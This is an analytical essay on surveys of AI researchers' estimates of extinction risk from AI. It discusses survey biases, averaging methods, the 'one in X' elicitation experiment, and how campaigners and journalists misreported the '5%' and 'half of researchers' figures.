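The outcomes question also required respondents to divide 100% among a list of outcomes they had not written, and the length of such a list affects the answers. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people assigning probabilities to a list of events lean towards giving each event an equal share. They suggest that people typically start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then adjust too little towards what they actually believe. This effect is called partition dependence because the estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided up. It raises the estimates for unlikely events and lowers those for likely ones.

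A question's wording can suggest how to divide up the possibilities without listing them. Ding and Feldman give a weather example in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, while people asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday tend to think of seven. The event is the same, but somebody without a forecast may lean towards 50% in the first case and 14% in the second. Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from a 2003 article with 603 Americans recruited online. Most of the effects appeared again, though weaker, and two of the tests gave no consistent support. In one of the original studies, people read an excerpt from a job candidate's letter of recommendation before estimating the candidate's chances. The median estimate was 40% when the question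 suggested a plain yes or no and 23% when it suggested a field of rivals, so having some relevant information did not remove the effect.

A simple formula shows what this could do to the 5%. Let *q* be the probability a person would give after full reflection, *n* the number of possibilities they see, and *w* the weight they leave on the equal split. The answer they write down is

*p* = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*q*.

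With five boxes, an equal split puts 20% in each. A researcher who believes the chance is 1% but gives the equal split a fifth of the weight would write 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%. In that case, most of the widely cited figure would come from the number of boxes.

Nobody has measured *w* for AI researchers, but answers to the other extinction questions limit how large it can be. Those questions ask for a single probability, so the natural division is into two possibilities, that extinction happens or that it doesn't, and an equal split gives each 50%. A respondent who puts a fifth of the weight on the equal split can't answer less than 10%. At least half of those who got the general version answered 5% or less, so their weight on it can be a tenth at most. If people lean on the equal split as heavily in the five-box question, a tenth of the weight adds two points to an answer there, and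 an answer of 5% reflects a belief of 3.3% or more. The quarter of respondents in 2022 who put exactly 0% on the worst outcome evidently didn't lean on the equal split at all.

So partition dependence might lower the median by a point or two. It could affect the means more, because they are sensitive to high answers. Here is the full set for 2023, as AI Impacts reports it.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean | Median |
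|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |

Three of the five means are within three points of 20%, which would be expected if many people started from equal shares, but also if they had no strong view. The mean for a catastrophe rose from 9% with five boxes to about 16.5% with one. This also fits the equal-shares explanation, since an equal split is 20% with five boxes and 50% with one. If the change of format explained the whole rise, the average weight on the equal split would be about a quarter, and the average belief behind the 9% would be nearer 5%. But the two questions differ in other ways, so this is an extreme case.

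Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. AI researchers know a great deal about AI but have no special knowledge of how civilisations end, so there is no reason to think they are immune. The AI Impacts list is balanced, with two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one, but separate boxes for extinction, disempowerment and other catastrophes would probably have produced a larger total for disaster.

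### The charge of loaded questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who read the questions and declined to take part, told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Dietterich liked some of the questions but thought the survey as a whole focused on how much people should worry, when policy needs a careful analysis of each risk. Dietterich objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and said that under that assumption almost any result could be made to support an alarming conclusion.

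Only one of the four extinction questions asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists, and the other three drew higher means, so that assumption didn't push the answers up. Dietterich's wider point is harder to answer. Even a 1% chance of human extinction is alarming, so very few of the available answers would have reassured anybody. A sceptic who thinks the chance is tiny but not zero has to write 0 or work out how many zeros to put after the decimal point. Lay people have given vastly smaller estimates when researchers first showed them the odds of other rare events.

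Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained that it dwelt on extinction without specifying a mechanism and left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. The loss-of-control question does give a mechanism, though a vague one, and it got the highest answers. More detail might therefore have made the results more alarming, though it would also have made them easier to dispute.

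Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist who has studied how effective altruists raise alarm about AI, looks at the funding. Weiss-Blatt said some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because they think it crowds out other problems, and that more of them now doubt whether effective altruism should set the agenda for the industry and its regulation. According to Scientific American, AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. In the journal version of the results, Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders. Weiss-Blatt's objection concerns the choice of subject, so it would stand even if every question were flawless.

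Grace replied in the same article that researchers' views on existential risk deserve "at least one survey", without excluding other concerns. Grace also mentioned having written at length on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and said opinions within AI Impacts are more varied than people think.

The reply to criticism of the method is that AI Impacts tested its questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey, and that it used several wordings. Also, in 2023, half of the respondents (1,345 people) rated their concern about eleven harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

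Interviews are good at catching confusing questions but much less good at catching slanted ones, because a clear question can still steer the person who answers it. AI Impacts describes several rounds of interviews for the questions that were new in 2023, and among the four extinction questions only the 100-year variant was new. Answers stay fairly stable when the wording changes the cause or the time limit. But all the wordings share the perspective Dietterich was complaining about, so similar answers can't rule out bias from that perspective.

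The third part of the reply is the best, but not everything on the list of eleven was an everyday harm. One item was a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causing a catastrophe, and another was AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions. About half of the respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a highly capable machine with slightly wrong goals will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If the three variants came last, as Grace describes, those respondents had just read a case for worrying, with no case against it. But AI Impacts also asked 671 people how far public concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstanding AI research, which could have pushed them the other way. Of these, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

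Respondents received these blocks at random, so the objection that the framing was loaded can be partly tested. If reading Russell's argument raised people's estimates, or rating misinformation and inequality first lowered them, the groups' extinction answers should differ. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so critics can check whether the surrounding questions shaped the 5% figure.

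## How thousands of answers became one percentage

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general question about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment. Most people who cite the results quote a single number, which depends on how they summarize the answers. To see how much that number can vary, suppose ten researchers put the chance at 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. Four of the ten researchers gave 10% or more. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a one in twenty chance of a catastrophe, that the average estimate is about one in six, or that 40% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher. A more skeptical journalist could just as truthfully write that a fifth of researchers see no risk and that nine in ten think a catastrophe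 is less likely than not.

| | Ten invented answers | General question, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 10 | 1,321 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | 47% |
| Highest answer | 80% | 100% |

### The shape of the real answers

The real answers were even more spread out than the invented ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that they ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty, or 66 people, gave an answer that was 0% or rounds to it, and at least as many answered 70% or more. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points, larger than the mean.

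The number of zeros is probably well above 66, since a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey gave the worst outcome on the five-outcome question a probability of zero. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents to the same question in 2023 gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a probability above zero, so at most 36% ruled out the bad one.

Between the extremes, respondents favoured round numbers, which is why so few answers to the general question fell between 5% and 10%. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more, so about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Very probably nearly all of them answered exactly 5%.

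Because so many respondents answered 5%, the median is hard to move. It stays at 5% as long as more than half of respondents give at least 5% and fewer than half give at least 10%. It therefore did not change between 2022 and 2023, even though the share giving at least 10% on the five-outcome question fell from 48% to 38%. People's tendency to answer 5% partly explains why the figure has held steady since 2016, as campaigners point out. Opinion could have shifted a good deal in either direction without changing the median.

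The mean depends mostly on the upper half of the answers. Between 50% and 53% of the respondents who got the general question answered 5% or less, and together they contributed at most 2.7 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The people who answered 70% or more, perhaps only one in twenty, contributed at least 3.5 points.

Kauk also put the general question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Because the answers are so close together, it hardly matters which average anyone quotes. The models' agreement is not independent evidence about the risk, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk warns that the models' answers may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

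### Which average suits a decision

The highest answers can rise without changing the median, while small changes to the middle answers have little effect on the mean. If both of the invented researchers who said 5% had said 1% instead, the median would fall to 1.5% but the mean only to 15.5%.

For a decision about a rare but enormous loss, the mean has the better claim in principle. Imagine a minister who consults the ten researchers, has no idea which of them is right and trusts them all equally. The minister's own probability should then be the average of theirs,

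*P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₀) / 10,

because each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of being the one to believe. The expected loss is *P* multiplied by the size of the loss, and the researcher who said 80% accounts for about half of it. Suppose a precaution would remove the danger at a tenth of the cost of the catastrophe. It is worth buying if the chance is 16.3% and a waste of money if the chance is 5%. A minister who goes by the median ignores how alarmed the most worried adviser is, which is an odd thing to do when the worst case is the reason for asking.

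The problem with averaging the answers is that it gives equal weight to a researcher who types 80% after years of thought and one who types it to get to the next page. Careless answers near the bottom of the scale don't cancel out, because someone whose considered view is 1% can err downwards by at most one point but upwards by ninety-nine. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect, in which estimates of events with a probability near zero come out too high. If one respondent in twenty had typed a number at random, those answers would have added about 2.5 points to the mean and hardly changed the median. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the individual guesses are poor. That works best when people err in both directions.

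So the mean is the right average for the decision, but it is easier to inflate. With human extinction, the choice of average may not matter much. If all 8 billion people alive would die, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths and a 16.2% chance means 1.3 billion. Few governments would act on one of those figures and ignore the other.

*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, a paper on public warnings of disaster, defends using such rough numbers. It compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned of danger before the 1986 launch without large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that someone has to extract them from experts' qualitative judgements because there is no better evidence to wait for when doing nothing is one of the options.

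The paper also discusses an objection called Pascal's mugging. If a big enough disaster justifies action at any probability, however tiny, anyone can block anything by describing one. The reply is that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is true of 5% and 16%, but it would not be true of one in 30 million, a figure ordinary people have given when researchers asked them in a different way. For 8 billion people, one in 30 million comes to about 270 expected deaths.

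### The "1 in X" experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on predicting existential risks in 2022 and, alongside it, surveyed 912 college graduates as its sample of the public. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. When the survey asked for percentages, the graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from any cause.

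The team then asked the same group again using a different method. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a person in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples | Ratio |
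|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, whereas all the differences in wording between the AI Impacts survey's extinction questions moved the median by a factor of two.

The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which caused the difference, though there are reasons to suspect both. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis (2023)* explains that people can see the same risk differently depending on how the number is written, as with a 5% chance and a 1 in 20 chance. Percentages below 1% need awkward decimals, such as 0.0000033% for one in 30 million. The "1 in X" format can also mislead, because some readers take a larger X for a larger risk. A few of Karger's respondents may have made this mistake,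 but that can't explain a median so low.

The examples may have pulled the answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 pulls them up. Karger discussed this possibility in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the team repeated the exercise with the public after removing the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number shown. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just saying that the risk is very low. Either way, for those people "1 in 30 million" would mean roughly "as unlikely as anything you have shown me", and like the 2% figure, it would not be the result of a calculation.

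There is a further reason for caution about very small numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability really gives the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *a* is that probability, *f* the chance that the argument is flawed and *b* the probability of disaster if it is, the total is

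(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*.

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in 30 million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in 100,000 to the risk, which is 300 times the calculated figure. A person therefore needs an extremely reliable argument that AI is safe to justify an estimate of one in 30 million, and the college graduates had been given a list of rare events instead. However, this point from Ord and colleagues doesn't justify the 2% estimate, since nobody in the survey had to give an argument for that number either.

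### Grace's reply

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace addresses the concern that researchers who write 5% may mean something like 0.01% or 0.000001%. Grace thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem, because someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%.

Karger's respondents don't fit this argument well. Their median estimate for extinction from all causes was exactly 5%, and the same people later put it at one in 15 million. Perhaps they meant the 5% and not the later number, but people can evidently write 5% in one format and a tiny probability in another.

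Grace's argument from the rest of the distribution is much better. If researchers who answered 5% really meant less than 1%, the higher answers are hard to explain. Nearly half of the researchers gave 10% or more on the general question. It would be strange if all of them were confused and meant to enter tiny numbers, and just as strange if they meant what they wrote while almost nobody truly held a view around 5%.

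This argument supports the mean better than the median. If everyone who answered 5% or less in 2023 really meant a negligible chance, and everyone else meant what they wrote, the median would be negligible, since slightly more than half of the answers were 5% or less. The mean would still be at least 13.5%, and the share giving 10% or more would still be 47%. Grace similarly remarks that many of the 0% and 1% answers may well stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. That is right for 0% and 1%, but the median would fall if the people who wrote 5% also meant a much smaller chance.

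Grace also argues that if examples of rare events made people's estimates more realistic, people who think about AI risk at length should lower their estimates, since they come across such examples. But the researchers who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines had the higher median estimate. This is suggestive, but worried people are also likelier to spend time on the subject, as Grace and colleagues accept. They also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. Those percentages can't be right, because the two groups would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among the 970 or so others.

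It is unclear whether the effect exists among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers' knowledge of AI and quantitative training may make them less easily swayed by a list of examples. That is plausible, but the reduction was six orders of magnitude, so even a much weaker effect could be large. If the effect divided researchers' answers by 600 instead of 600,000, a 5% answer would become about one in 12,000.

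When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, nobody had run the test on experts or on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Karger's team had repeated it on the public with the shortened list and had begun a larger experiment on rare events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning. Early results from a few hundred people indicated that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether that would hold up. Grace wrote in October 2025 of having heard of the six-orders effect only once. The evidence for the effect therefore comes from one research team and one group of American graduates. That is too little to discard the researchers' 5%, but the AI Impacts survey can't rule the effect out, because every version of its extinction questions asked for a percentage.

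### What a researcher may mean by 5%

Some of the researchers who wrote 5% may have calculated it. A person might multiply a 50% chance of HLMI this century by a 20% chance of losing control of it and a 50% chance that this ends in catastrophe, which gives 5%. Calculations like this should often produce answers such as 3%, 7% or 12%, but few answers fell between 5% and 10%. This suggests either that few people calculated their estimates or that most of those who did rounded the result.

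For others, 5% may be a way of writing "unlikely but possible". Karger describes Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a *New York Times* podcast that one has to be an optimist about AI. Asked whether that meant a zero chance of extinction, Khan said it was not zero but, in Karger's paraphrase, "maybe like 15%". That answer is clear in conversation, but as a probability it is three times the researchers' median. AI Impacts' data cleaning makes loose answers slightly harder to tell from precise estimates. The team recorded "<20" as 20, and by the same rule "<5" would count as 5%.

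A third group may have had no estimate, only a reluctance to write zero. Scientists learn not to call things impossible, and the survey had no "I don't know" option. Grace's point about whole numbers has some force here, since 1% would have avoided zero as well as 5%. But for people who think of probabilities in steps of five, as many respondents seem to, 5% is the smallest number above zero.

These readings support different claims. A worked-out 5% can go into a cost-benefit calculation, where it can be multiplied by 8 billion people to estimate expected deaths. A 5% that stands for "unlikely but possible" can't be used that way, but it does show that the researcher does not dismiss the danger. A 5% that stands for "I never say never" shows very little, because the same researcher might have given that answer about a far less plausible catastrophe. The survey had no question about how respondents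 arrived at their numbers, so nobody can say how many of the 5% answers belong to each group. There is less doubt about the 47% who answered 10% or more, because someone who only wants to avoid saying zero has no reason to go that high.

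## How campaigners, journalists and critics used the figures

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe became famous in the spring of 2023. It comes from the loss-of-control version of a question in the 2022 survey, where 81 of the 162 answers were 10% or higher.

The share was below half on the general variant, which had a median of 5%, and 48%, or about 268 people, on the question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI. "Half" was exactly right for one question and nearly right for another. Most of the distortion came from the wording people used around it.

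### "Half of AI researchers"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American group known for its warnings about social media. In 2023 they presented slides about AI to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and on 13 April Harris shared a video of the resulting talk, "The A.I. Dilemma". According to the transcript on Singju Post, the speakers said that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI", then repeated the claim for emphasis. The center lists the claim among the talk's major takeaways.

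Harris and Raskin's mention of control shows which variant of the question they meant, and 50% is the correct share for it. But they attributed the views of 162 respondents to "AI researchers" in general and shortened "extinction or severe disempowerment" to extinction.

Three weeks earlier they had used the figure in a *New York Times* essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The essay is more careful than the talk in two respects. It includes disempowerment in the outcome, and it refers to "half of those surveyed" instead of half of all researchers. However, they described the danger as coming "from future A.I. systems", which is close to the wording of the general variant, which had a median of 5%. They also described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial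 intelligence companies", from which a reader would conclude that more than 350 leading figures had given such an answer. In fact 81 people had done so on one question and about 268 on another, and AI Impacts had found them by writing to people who had published papers at two conferences, including students.

Other writers then copied from the essay rather than the survey. On 17 April 2023, *Hold your AI horses, experts warn*, a column in the South African technology magazine Stuff, repeated the essay's figure and comparison and described the source as a survey of 700 academics and researchers.

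*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) went furthest in simplifying the result. In this TIME essay of 25 April, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wrote that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction", and later referred to "half of all AI researchers". The later wording left out that the figure described only survey respondents, and that the question was about loss of control leading to extinction or disempowerment. Tegmark did link to AI Impacts' results, which gave the 17% response rate and showed that a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero.

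In an NBC interview with Harris and Raskin, the presenter Lester Holt described the survey result more accurately than either essay did. He said that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", which closely matches the 48% on the outcomes question. His only omission was the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist. When Holt asked for Raskin's own view, Raskin answered "I don't know!" and went on to talk about aeroplanes. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a transcript of the interview.

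### Would you board the plane?

The talk, the *New York Times* essay and the NBC interview all compared AI to an aeroplane. Harari and colleagues asked whether people would still board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

Nobody would board the plane, even with the statistic corrected from "half" to "two in five" and from 10% to the median of 5%. Passenger jets have a fatal crash less than once in a million flights, and an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing would never get permission to fly. The comparison is doubtful for other reasons.

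In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check from 9 May 2023, Mathias Sundin objected to the aeroplane comparison. Nobody knew how to build a machine with general intelligence, he argued, so there was no aeroplane, or even a blueprint for one. He likened asking AI researchers about the danger to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, just as the Wright brothers' ignorance wouldn't have shown that jumbo jets were safe. The objection has also weakened as AI has advanced. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a year of "breathtaking leaps" in what the best systems could do unaided. It also offered a version of the comparison that answers most of Sundin's complaint, in which Boeing's head of safety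 tells you that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe.

The aeroplane comparison also ignores time. A flight lasts hours, but the 2022 questions had no time limit. If the 10% were spread evenly over a century, the risk would be about 0.1% a year, or one in 950. That is still far more than anyone accepts from a nuclear power station, but people would have decades to notice faults and change the design. The comparison is fair only if the danger comes all at once, for instance when someone switches on a machine that nobody can switch off. Many campaigners believe it will, but many researchers expect gradual development with plenty of warning, and for them the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

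The comparison also leaves out the reason for travelling. Suppose that arriving safely is worth *B* and that dying in a crash costs *L*. Boarding is worth it if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, or *B*/*L* > *p*/(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of a crash. With *p* at 10%, the trip must be worth at least a ninth of what you would lose by dying, and with *p* at 5%, a nineteenth. No holiday is worth that much. A heart operation may be, and patients do accept operations with a 10% death rate when the disease would otherwise kill them. Harari and colleagues grant that AI could help to defeat cancer and find new medicines, but argue that benefits are worthless if the foundation collapses. That is true if the collapse happens. It doesn't settle how much risk of collapse is worth running, which depends on what people would lose by waiting.

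The campaigners' case on consent is stronger than their plane analogy suggests, because a passenger can refuse to board, just as a patient can refuse an operation. Harari and colleagues write that AI companies are in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane", and most people have not agreed to board. Many who would accept a 5% risk for themselves in return for a large benefit would think it wrong to impose the same risk on everybody else.

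Finally, the aeroplane comparison gives the engineers a single view, while the researchers surveyed held several. In 2022 they gave, on average, a combined probability of 50% to the two good outcomes of HLMI and 31% to the two bad ones. A quarter gave the worst outcome no probability at all. In a faithful version, half the engineers would warn of a 10% chance of a crash, a quarter would say a crash was impossible, and the group as a whole would expect a good flight. A sensible passenger would still refuse to board, but would also want to know why people who built the same aeroplane disagreed so much.

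Tegmark's comparison in TIME is weaker on this point. He imagines that half of all astronomers give an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Astronomers work from shared measurements of an orbit, and their estimates converge as more measurements come in. If a quarter of them said 0% while others said 50%, people would suspect a mistake in the data. An asteroid also has no benefits and no builders, so nobody loses anything by deflecting it.

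### The fact-checkers

Critics quickly pointed out the source of the "half" claim. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher whom Scientific American later interviewed about the 2023 survey, examined AI Impacts' anonymised data. In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false. The article draws on a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher" and was unconvinced by the survey. Weiss-Blatt considered it a stretch to present 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers.

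A random sample of 162 people measures opinion about equally well in a field of ten thousand or a million. Its margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the loss-of-control result is compatible with 42% to 58% of the sort of people who answer. But the sample was random only among respondents, who were 17% of the authors AI Impacts contacted from two conferences. Mitchell's count of 81 people is useful because it shows readers that someone had to generalise, whereas "half of AI researchers" sounds like a measurement of the whole field.

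In Sundin's version of the complaint, the response rate was 4%, which is the 162 answers divided by the 4,271 people contacted. This counts everyone who was given a different variant of the question as a refusal. By that method, a survey that split its sample evenly among ten wordings would have a 10% response rate for each, even if everybody replied.

Sundin also accuses the campaigners of picking the question with the most alarming answer. That is fair for the medians, since the loss-of-control variant had twice the median of the other two questions. The choice of question matters less for the "half" claim, because the outcomes question had more than three times as many answers and produced 48%. To show the effect of selective quotation, Sundin offers a rival headline from the same data: "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" That figure is the sum of the means for the two good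 outcomes. Sundin also counts 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, compared with 50 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. Sundin concludes that the survey is one piece of evidence among many, which people should neither ignore nor put at the centre of an argument.

Weiss-Blatt was less moderate, and compared AI Impacts' work on AI safety to an anti-vaccine activist's research on vaccines. The comparison is unfair in at least one way, because Weiss-Blatt found the survey's weak points in AI Impacts' own published data. Weiss-Blatt also treats the lack of a journal publication as a sign of poor quality, although the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the nearly identical 2016 survey. The point about funding is stronger. Weiss-Blatt reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation with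 the bleakest view of AI, handled AI Impacts' funds as its fiscal sponsor, and that the Future of Life Institute had supported the project in the past. Tegmark was thus quoting research by a group that Tegmark's own institute had once helped to fund. That doesn't change anyone's answer to the survey, but it makes the figure look less independent.

Weiss-Blatt asked the *New York Times* and TIME to print corrections. TIME last modified the page with Tegmark's essay in August 2026, and the page still contains both statements about half of AI researchers.

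### The headlines of January 2024

AI Impacts had made it easy to report the result as a risk of extinction alone. Its page for the 2022 results puts the question about extinction or severe disempowerment under the heading "Extinction from AI". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the "median chance of human extinction from AI in general" as 5% and puts the question's full wording in a footnote, which journalists seldom copy.

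When the 2023 results came out, Scientific American found that the headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This combines the cause from one variant of the survey question with the number from another, because respondents asked about losing control gave a median of 10%. Gizmodo also wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. In fact, 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so the share above zero must be larger.

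Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, quoted the outcome in full and reported the 100-year variant as well, which few others did. But Felton called the two 5% figures "mean" predictions. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, so the error made the average estimate look about a third of its actual size. Felton also quoted a statement in Grace and colleagues' preprint that up to 51.4% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10 percent" chance. The journal version has "at least 10%", and the difference matters because people who answer in round numbers are especially likely to answer exactly 10%.

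BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributes the 5% chance to "over 1,500" researchers, although it later quotes the correct total of 2,778. About 1,560 of the 2,704 people who answered the outcomes question (57.8%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which may be where the figure comes from. If so, BroBible reported everyone at or above the 5% median as having said 5%.

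Headlines of the form "researchers say there's a 5% chance" also suggest that the researchers reached a joint estimate, when only about a fifth of them answered 5% on the outcomes question. A hurried reader can also take the headline to mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

How much each of these changes matters depends on which part of the question goes missing.

| Change | Example | Effect on the figure |
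|---|---|---|
| Respondents become "AI researchers" | Tegmark | 50% becomes 40% if worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply |
| One variant becomes the whole survey | "The A.I. Dilemma" | The 2022 median was 10% on this variant and 5% on the other two questions |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment becomes extinction | Gizmodo, BroBible | Unknown; if a fifth of each answer was for extinction, 5% becomes 1% |
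| The assumption that HLMI will exist disappears | Holt on NBC | 10% becomes 8% for someone who gives HLMI an 80% chance |
| The median becomes the mean | Felton | 5% stands in for 16.2% |

Felton's mistake understates the danger by more than most of the others exaggerate it. The most common mistake is changing "extinction or severe disempowerment" to "extinction", and it is the only one in the table whose effect nobody can estimate from the data.

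### "Only a 5% chance"

The same median can also serve as reassurance. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 99.9%. In *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance*, a Business Insider article about that estimate, Altchek contrasted it with the survey of some 2,700 researchers and wrote that the survey indicated "only a 5% chance". A 5% risk is small next to 99.9%, but far larger than the risks that regulators allow from aircraft or medicines. When IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) asked Katja Grace whether 5% was good or bad news, Grace called it "totally bad news". The same article quotes Jon Marler of the security company VikingCloud, who wished that more people would ask what happens to the confidential information that businesses feed into AI systems. The size of the number hardly mattered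 to Marler, because he thought the subject of extinction was taking attention from more immediate problems.

Optimists can cite the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. Gizmodo reported this figure alongside the 5%, as a fair summary should. Quoted alone, it is open to the objections that critics raised against "half", because it describes the 15% who replied, not the whole field, and assumes that HLMI will exist. The bar is also low, since someone who gives 40% to good outcomes, 35% to bad ones and the rest to neutral ones counts among the 68%. An advocate of faster development can't consistently dismiss the survey for its response rate and also cite it as evidence that AI researchers are optimistic.

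### From a survey to a treaty

Policy writers tend to quote the figures more accurately than newspapers do, but they also use them to support larger claims. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress toward machines far more capable than people. Their draft agreement would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than companies used to train many near-frontier models of 2025. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end AI chips outside monitored facilities.

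Their main citation of the survey is careful. They write that 38% of "survey respondents at top AI conferences" gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and they state that the question assumed machines would come to outperform humans at all tasks. They also chose the question variant that produced the lowest share, although another produced 51%.

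Elsewhere in the same paper the wording is looser. In the introduction, Scher and colleagues cite the survey and two other sources for the statement that many experts see "around a 10% chance" of future AI advances causing human extinction. This changes "at least" to "around" and drops both disempowerment and the condition. They then ask how governments should respond even if the chance were "only" 10%. This is a sound way to argue, since readers can consider what would follow from a 10% chance without accepting the figure. But they open the section on strategy with "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", which turns the supposition into a premise. A reader who skips the introduction would take 10% for an established estimate.

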